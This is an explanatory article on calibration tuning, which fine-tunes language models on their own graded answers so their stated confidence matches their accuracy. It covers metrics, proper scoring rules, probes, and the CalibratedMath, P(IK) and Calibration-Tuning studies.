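# Fine-tuning language models on their own graded answers to produce calibrated confidence

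## What calibrated confidence is and why models are trained for it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. If each answer came with a probability that it is correct, a person could check the doubtful answers, and a program could drop them or send them to a stronger model. This only works if the probabilities match how often the answers are right, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

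One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example here is a graded answer, made up of a question, the model's own answer, and a label marking the answer right or wrong. Researchers call the procedure calibration tuning when they use graded answers from many tasks in the hope that the model's calibration will carry over to new ones.

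### Three forms of stated confidence

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. The simplest way to get it is to have the model write a number ("Confidence: 90%") or a phrase such as "highly likely". Phrases must then be converted into numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this. One used a survey in which 123 people assigned numbers to such phrases, and the other used the average accuracy of the answers the model had given with each phrase.

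Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without having the model write it out. One way is to show the model a question with its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability of the "yes" or "true" token. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")). Another way is to add a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

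The choice between the three often depends on how much access the user has to the model. Any chatbot can give a written number. Token probabilities require an interface that exposes them, which many commercial ones do not, and an added classifier requires the model's weights.

A model's confidence that an answer is correct differs from the probability it assigns to the answer's wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, and longer strings get lower probabilities whatever they mean. Kapoor and colleagues found that perplexity, a length-adjusted measure of how probable the wording is, generally did not predict whether a free-form answer was correct. Sampling the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree (self-consistency) avoids the wording problem but requires many runs per question.

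### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so about 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the confidence values match accuracy.

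To illustrate the standard metrics, suppose a model gives 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 70% to five others, two of which are right. Its overall accuracy, or base rate, is 60%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.3, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

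AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The four right answers at 90% have higher confidence than the three wrong answers at 70%, which makes 12 pairs, and tie with the one wrong answer at 90%, which makes 4. The two right answers at 70% tie with the three wrong answers at 70% in 6 pairs and have lower confidence than the wrong answer at 90% in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 0.71.

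The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers sum to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.50, so the score is 2.50 / 10 = 0.25.

Two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers make a useful comparison.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
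|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 70% on five | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the rest | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

A model that always states its average accuracy has a perfect ECE, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so its confidence can't be used to pick out errors. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same point with a classifier that replaces every top probability with its overall accuracy. A low ECE reported alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

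The Brier score depends on both properties. Meteorologists decompose it into the squared calibration gap, minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy), plus base rate × (1 − base rate). For the first row of the table, that is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24. The last term depends on the task, not on the stated confidence, so comparing Brier scores across tasks can be misleading. A model that always states the base rate scores 0.25 on a task where it is right half the time and 0.09 on one where it is right nine times in ten.

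In real data as well, a confidence signal can have better calibration but lower resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared recalibrated confidence phrases with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models had answered with 28% accuracy. The phrases had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but their confidence values clustered near the base rate. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. In the same data, switching from 15 bins to 10 cut the ECE of a classifier on the models' activations from 0.050 to 0.034 without changing any prediction.

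*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open conjectures in geometric analysis. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's mean forecast was 0.617, but it solved only 9, or 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than stating 50% on every problem would have earned. The AUROC was still 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The model had chosen the problems itself as ones it had at least an even chance of solving. Nine successes, some of which share a proof strategy, are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but the miscalibration is far too large to be due to chance.

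### How right and wrong labels teach a probability

Each graded answer is labeled 1 or 0, and a probability comes only from averaging these labels. Suppose nothing in the model's activations distinguishes ten answers, six of which are right. The model must then give all ten the same confidence q.

Log loss, the usual training loss, is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 gives a mean loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984, because the higher confidence adds more loss on the wrong answers than it removes on the right ones.

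The general case takes two lines. If a share p of the indistinguishable answers is right, the expected loss and its derivative are

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The derivative is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum, at q = p. Squared error, the loss behind the Brier score, gets to the same place by algebra:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

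The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.33 at 0.9. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) derives the same split for forecasts of any quantity, where the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast mean and the true mean.

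During training, log loss pushes the model's logit (the raw score from which it computes q) by the label minus q for each answer. Suppose the model gets six of ten answers right. If it states 0.9 for all ten, the six right answers push the logit up by 0.1 each and the four wrong ones push it down by 0.9 each, for a net downward push of 3.0. If it states 0.6, the upward and downward pushes total 2.4 each, so the confidence stays where it is.

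Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as one where a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. Many reasonable-looking losses don't meet this condition. Absolute error, for instance, averages 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q in the example, which is lowest at q = 1, so training on it would teach the model to state certainty about answers that are right 60% of the time.

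The loss is lowest when, for each group of answers the model can distinguish from the rest, its confidence equals the fraction of that group that is right. If it can't tell any answers apart, the best it can do is give its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which yields an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Minimizing the loss therefore produces calibration, but the model can only separate right answers from wrong ones using information it already computes or can learn to compute.

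The derivation also applies to expected loss, whereas training minimizes the average loss on a finite set of examples. Guo and colleagues observed that once an image classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, training can lower the loss further just by raising the classifier's confidence. They linked this to the overconfidence of large networks on new images. Also, if a model learns from trivia questions how often its answers are correct, that frequency may not hold for questions about law.

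### Temperature scaling, probes and LoRA

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to correct confidence that is too high or too low across the board. It divides a model's logits by one number T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out labelled examples; a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Guo and colleagues made it the standard method for neural networks. Because T is positive, the order of the logits does not change, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a classifier's choices. For a single yes-or-no confidence, it also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, and therefore the AUROC.

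For the ten invented answers, the best T is about 2.3, which turns 90% into 73% and 70% into 59%. This lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.13. Temperature scaling can't bring it to zero, because the second group's accuracy is 40% and no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the rescaled logit, could match both groups exactly. Neither method can make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

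A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a model whose weights are frozen. It learns from graded answers which activation patterns accompany correct ones. If the probe can predict correctness, the activations contain information about it, though the model may not use that information.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the model while training relatively few parameters. It freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 product has about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning on GPT-3. Unlike a probe, LoRA can change the model's activations, so it can build features for judging correctness that the frozen model lacks.

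### What models state when simply asked

Training for calibrated confidence would be unnecessary if prompting alone produced it, and in 2023 there was some evidence in favor of prompting. Chatbots at the time were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer and tends to make a model's own probabilities less calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that written confidence was often better calibrated than those probabilities. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's written confidence had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for probabilities estimated by repeated sampling.

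Small and mid-sized models still mostly state a few high confidence values. Ghosh and colleagues collected 15,000 numerical replies from Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. The researchers also let the models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Under this scoring, a model that is more than two-thirds sure should answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. When the models gave the same confidence as a number and as a phrase, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.13. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also found that the form matters. In scenarios built to be uncertain, one model wrongly expressed certainty 80% of the time as a number and 14% of the time in words. Reasoning models, which write out long working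 before they answer, also state mostly high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled three of them in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), and fewer than 5% of responses carried a confidence below 0.5.

Coarse confidence scores limit a user's choice of thresholds. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, got only eight distinct values from Qwen3-32B on a film-review dataset, and more than half of the scores were exactly 95%. A user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of the predictions, because the next lower threshold discarded 23.6% but reached only 97.9% accuracy. Weighting each written digit by its token probability gave hundreds of distinct values but improved discrimination little, raising the average AUROC across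 four datasets from 0.661 to 0.670.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about level with a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.143, so its confidence clearly helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

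Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. GPT-5.6-sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average at spotting AI-generated portraits, with a mean confidence 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, its stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. On the geometry conjectures, the Ultra version's forecasts were 51 points too high. The three gaps aren't directly comparable because the questions and prompts differed, but they make it hard to argue that a frontier model's stated confidence can be trusted on a task where nobody has checked it.

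### The confidence-faithfulness gap

Models might overstate their confidence because they have no internal signal that tracks their accuracy, or because they have one but it doesn't affect the confidence they state. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its accuracy, and used a separate prompt to have it rate its confidence without solving the question. They then trained two linear probes on the models' activations, one to predict the measured accuracy and the other to predict the stated confidence.

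Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's reading correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction was below 0.04 at every layer.

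Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees depending on the layer, compared with about 79 for random sets, so any overlap is small.

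The confidence direction also has a causal effect on the confidence a model states. To test this, Miao and Ungar computed the direction from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations. Adding a multiple of it to Llama's activations while the model wrote its rating raised its mean stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the mean to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe's output to set the size of the adjustment for each question. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

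*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a similar mismatch in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, where probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on items for which stated confidence was near chance. It is less clear how much self-knowledge such probes detect. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. Some of the signal may therefore reflect only that certain kinds of questions are hard, which is still useful for calibration but could fail as a cue when the questions change.

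Miao and Ungar conclude that the fault lies in the readout, and that correcting it is a more direct remedy than retraining. Their evidence covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers. The method needs a separate pass to generate the confidence, and a record of which answers were right to train the accuracy probe. Fine-tuning on graded answers uses the same labels to build the correction into the model's weights.

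## The first experiments in 2022: arithmetic and trivia

This line of work began with two studies in 2022. In May, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. In July, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right.

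Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies. Lin and colleagues used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model davinci, which OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw on January 4, 2024. Kadavath and colleagues used in-house Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The error figures below are therefore out of date, but calibration does not automatically improve as models do. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 recent models for their confidence, the newer ones were not always better calibrated.

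### CalibratedMath and its training targets

Lin and colleagues needed questions that a program could grade and whose difficulty for GPT-3 varied predictably. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 types of arithmetic problem, each split into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format (1000 or 1,000). Using arithmetic also kept GPT-3 from looking calibrated just by repeating the confidence people express in its training text, because its mistakes were unlike human ones. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at products like 2 × 3 × 7.

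The training set, called Add-subtract, used seven of the 21 types: ordinary sums and differences, reworded versions of both, rounding, number sequences and sums of three numbers. Lin and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of the 109 sub-tasks in these types, had GPT-3 answer them, and used the share it got right as the target confidence for the whole sub-task. In one example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that 6 + 5 + 7 is 17. The target for that answer was still 36%, GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task.

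Lin and colleagues averaged GPT-3's accuracy over each type of question, then trained it to reproduce the resulting number as text. Training on individual right and wrong labels would instead leave the averaging to the loss. Their method was easy to run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they considered it less principled than reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule. They also recognized that it can produce poor targets. For example, GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low confidence target.

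The same weakness limited how long Lin and colleagues could train. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions from a sub-task right and already states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one. The target for both is 50%, so further training pulls two perfect forecasts towards 50%. The loss against the targets kept falling while the Brier score on individual training questions leveled off or rose, so they stopped after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples.

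### Results on two shifted test sets

Lin and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence would still match its accuracy on types of problem absent from training. They used two test sets, each differing from Add-subtract in its own way.

Multiply-divide has eight types of problem, including division, remainders and percentages. Each problem still has one right answer, and GPT-3 did somewhat worse on this set than on the training problems. Multi-answer has six types of problem with many acceptable answers, such as naming any prime number below 56. GPT-3 did much better on these, with a median accuracy across sub-tasks of 65%, against 21% in training. To stay calibrated on Multi-answer, the model had to state much higher confidence than was usual in its training targets.

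Lin and colleagues compared the stated numbers with two measures based on token probabilities. One was the probability GPT-3 gave to its own answer, with no extra training. The other was the probability it gave to the token "True" after the answer, once they had fine-tuned it with log loss on labels marking each answer right or wrong. They also included a constant baseline, which gives every answer the single probability that scored best on the training set. Their calibration error is an ECE with the same number of answers in each group. Lower is better throughout the table.

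| Measure | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant baseline | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers were much better calibrated than the two token-probability measures, which were both badly underconfident. The untrained measure was probably underconfident because GPT-3 had to spread its probability over the many acceptable answers. For the measure based on the "True" token, Lin and colleagues suspected overfitting, because they could not use their early-stopping rule with it.

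On multiply-divide, the stated numbers only matched the constant baseline on Brier score and had more than twice its ECE. The untrained answer probability had the best Brier score. Lin and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the stated numbers generalized well to both test sets.

The constant baseline also reveals GPT-3's average accuracy, because a constant's ECE is its distance from that accuracy. The published scores imply an accuracy of about 26% on the training set, 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Always stating the average accuracy for the task would have given Brier scores of about 0.245 on Multi-answer and 0.146 on Multiply-divide. GPT-3's stated confidences scored better than this on Multi-answer, so they did more than rise to a suitable average. On Multiply-divide they scored worse, but by less than the 0.036 or more that an ECE of 0.190 alone adds to the Brier score.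 They must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree, though miscalibration outweighed the benefit.

The range of confidences in the training data mattered a lot. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead and tested on Multi-answer, the Brier score of the stated numbers rose to 0.363. Their ECE rose to 0.407, slightly worse than the 0.395 from always giving the same confidence. Few sub-tasks in Multiply-divide have an accuracy above 50%, while most in Multi-answer do. The fine-tuned model also seemed to write only the exact percentages it had seen in training, so it had few high ones to use for easy questions.

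Some results depended on seemingly minor details. In a second version, GPT-3 chose among five categories instead of writing a number. Lin and colleagues first labeled the categories from "lowest" to "highest", then found that arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better. Trained on the same sub-task accuracies as the version that wrote numbers, the category version had a much worse Brier score on Multi-answer (0.290) but a much better one on Multiply-divide (0.127). The ranking on either test set is fragile, since two versions of one method differed this much.

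### What GPT-3 had learned

Fine-tuning may not have been necessary to get this result. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, by putting examples from the training set in the prompt with their target confidences. They drew new examples for every question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the last one. To get finer-grained confidence values, they averaged the five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with a few examples, began to improve at 25, and at 50 came close to the fine-tuned model on both test sets.

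Fifty examples can cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks and none of the test types, so it seems unlikely that GPT-3 learned a new way of judging its answers from them. Lin and colleagues think it more likely that the examples led GPT-3 to use features it had already learned in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text.

They then tested two less interesting explanations. The first was that GPT-3 had learned to convert its answer probabilities into written numbers. This does not fit the Multi-answer results, where the written numbers did far better than those probabilities. On Multiply-divide, the two measures' errors correlated only modestly across sub-tasks.

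The other explanation was that GPT-3 had learned to rely on surface cues, for example by giving low confidence whenever the numbers were long. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the same targets using only the number of digits, the operator and the number format. GPT-3's confidence in words had a only slightly better Brier score than the classifier on Multi-answer (0.290 against 0.297), but a substantially better one on Multiply-divide (0.127 against 0.177).

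The regression was also a weak baseline on Multiply-divide because it was trained only on addition and subtraction, so it had no data on how much harder multiplication makes a problem. GPT-3 could have learned this in pretraining. Its better performance therefore rules out a few crude rules as the explanation, but leaves open whether it was judging its own answers or just recognizing hard types of problem. GPT-3's training targets were its average accuracies on each type of problem, so recognizing the type would have been enough to fit them.

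Lin and colleagues also tested a linear probe on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, from a related GPT-3 model. The probe had a Brier score of 0.140 on Multiply-divide, better than the constant baseline, but its 0.312 on Multi-answer was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. In slides on the study, Lin and colleagues ruled out only the surface cues they had tested, and answered "Maybe" to the question of whether GPT-3 was using features from pretraining.

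### P(IK): predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues put the question differently. Their P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate that it will answer a question correctly, made before it has produced any answer. It applies to the question, so a lucky answer and an unlucky one to the same question get the same value. (They also asked models whether a proposed answer was true, the prompt that later researchers fine-tuned.)

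To create the labels, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they added the question to the training data 30 times, with 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Log loss on these copies is lowest when the model predicts a 20/30 probability of "I know", which is the share of right answers. Each question therefore had its own target, whereas CalibratedMath set one target for each question type.

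When labels are based on sampled answers, lucky guesses can look like knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, one of the CalibratedMath researchers, with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, so it would be labeled as mostly knowing the answer.

To produce the prediction, Kadavath and colleagues added a "value head", an extra output layer that turns the model's activations into a single logit. It sits beside the usual output layer and does not affect which words the model writes. They applied the training loss only at the last token of the question. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, so the method is not strictly a probe. They had also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early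 experiments.

Their main training source was TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on held-out trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

The classifier could have reached its AUROC on trivia just by recognizing hard questions, a doubt Ghosh and colleagues also raised about probes. The CalibratedMath results left this possibility open too. To test it, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right.

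On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model gave higher values on the questions that only it got right, so P(IK) contains some information specific to the model. But the differences are only 0.05 to 0.07, even on questions chosen so that one model was right and the other wrong.

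Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict whether the other would answer correctly. In predicting B's results, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.872 when it started from B and 0.846 when it started from A. In predicting A's results, it reached 0.863 from either starting model. The classifier could therefore learn most of the same information about one model by starting from the other.

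P(IK) did change with information in the prompt, which a fixed estimate of each question's difficulty would not explain. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although the training data contained no such articles.

### Training on one task or four

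The most important result for calibration tuning comes from comparing two training sets. One contained only TriviaQA, while the other added a mix of arithmetic problems, writing Python functions that pass a test, and LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a story passage. Neither included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 sampled answers were right, and scored P(IK) against that yes-or-no outcome. The table gives their results for the largest model.

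| Test task | Role in the four-task run | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier score: trivia only | Brier score: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Training task in both runs | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | Added to training | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | Added to training | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | Added to training | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
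| GSM8K | Held out of both runs | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only columns show how well a skill learned on trivia carries over to other tasks. On arithmetic, discrimination carried over much better than calibration. With no arithmetic in training, P(IK) separated the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928. But the values were poorly calibrated, and the Brier score of 0.194 was more than four times the score when arithmetic was included in training.

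On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained classifier gave low confidence to nearly every passage, including the many that the model could complete. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by stating 50% every time.

The four-task run improved all of these figures. But the results for arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python were no longer evidence that the skill carries over to untrained tasks, because the classifier had trained on graded answers from all three. The gains show that one model can learn to predict its success on several kinds of task at once without getting worse at trivia, but not how it would do on a fifth task.

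GSM8K is the only test of the classifier on a task it never trained on. AUROC there rose clearly, from 0.624 with trivia-only training to 0.752 with training on four tasks. The Brier score also fell, but Kadavath and colleagues point out that this is less meaningful. The model failed most GSM8K problems, so a classifier can score well by assigning low values to everything. The trivia-only classifier was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, and the four-task classifier was overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues still judged the four-task classifier better calibrated overall.

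Calibration tuning is motivated by the hope that varied training tasks help, but this experiment can't confirm that variety caused the higher AUROC. The added tasks included arithmetic, which GSM8K problems require, so training on trivia and arithmetic alone might have done as well. With only one held-out task, we also can't tell how typical the gain is.

The four-task classifier did respond more sensibly when Kadavath and colleagues added hints to GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution, and more consistently than with the trivia-only classifier. Misleading hints, which led to a wrong answer, also raised it, but less than good hints did. Hints copied from unrelated problems lowered it.

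Kadavath and colleagues released no code, but later researchers have run a similar test on open models. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without changing their weights. They recorded each model's activations at the end of trivia questions, averaged them separately for the questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a linear probe.

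The trivia-trained probe had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on naming a city's country and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K its AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.60, with the lowest for the largest model. The trivia-only P(IK) classifier had shown the same pattern, with 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.624 on GSM8K. Both did much better on arithmetic than on GSM8K, so the difficulty is probably not numbers themselves. It may just be harder to tell from reading a question whether a model will solve a problem with several steps.

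Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also examined self-knowledge by training a second classifier on a separate model's embeddings of the question, which contain no information about the model being judged. On trivia, this classifier beat the activation probe for five of the six models, but on the city questions the activation probe won for all six. Cues in a question's wording can therefore be enough on familiar subjects, but the model's own activations work better when the subject changes.

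The probe's AUROC on the GSM8K word problems stayed near chance however many trivia questions Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained it on, up to the full set of about 48,500. For a task that far from the training data, graded answers of another kind seem more likely to help than more trivia.

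## The calibration tuning procedure, step by step

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on at most four tasks. In *Calibration-Tuning*, presented at a workshop in March 2024, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues used 16 datasets and models whose weights anyone can download. They also gave the procedure its name. Later that year, in a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Kapoor and colleagues covered more models and added training on open-ended answers. Both papers use the same loss and nearly all the same settings.

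A model answers thousands of questions, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and LoRA fine-tuning trains a copy of the model to predict the marks. In an example from the NeurIPS paper, the question asks for the word for moving quickly on foot, with the feet not always touching the ground. The reference answer is "run", and the model answers "A bank run".

### Collecting the model's own answers

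The 16 datasets are public benchmarks that researchers often use to train models to follow instructions:

- science questions: ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQ
- everyday reasoning: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, CoPA and Winogrande
- reading comprehension: BoolQ, CosmosQA and MultiRC
- judging whether one sentence follows from another: RTE/SNLI, Adversarial NLI and the CommitmentBank
- math word problems: MathQA
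- sorting questions by type: TREC

Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 questions from this collection and held out 2,000 examples from training to use for temperature scaling. They left out MMLU, a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects, so they could test on it.

The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the question, and the model answers by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. This gives one answer and one label per question, whereas Kadavath and colleagues sampled and graded 30 answers per question.

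### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. A program compares the first token the model writes with the correct option. Open-ended answers are harder because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Searching the model's answer for the reference answer would miss this match. It can also mark wrong answers as correct. If the reference answer is "run", for example, a substring search accepts "a bank run".

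Kapoor and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader. The prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, presented as a student's. Under its instructions, the answer must be correct and specific, small differences in formatting don't matter, and a student who gives two different answers is wrong. The grader must reply with only "yes" or "no". For "A bank run" it should reply "no", which makes the label 0.

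To check the graders, some of the researchers hand-graded LLaMA-2 13B-chat's answers to open-ended questions from five MMLU subjects. They then computed the model's accuracy under each grading method. The table shows how far each result was from the accuracy under human grading, in percentage points.

| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
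| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Elementary math | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 was the best grader on average, but Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because it was faster and cheaper. On anatomy and elementary math it did slightly worse than the substring search.

These figures understate how many labels are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If a grader marks ten wrong answers as correct and ten correct answers as wrong out of 100, its estimate of overall accuracy is exact even though it mislabeled 20 answers.

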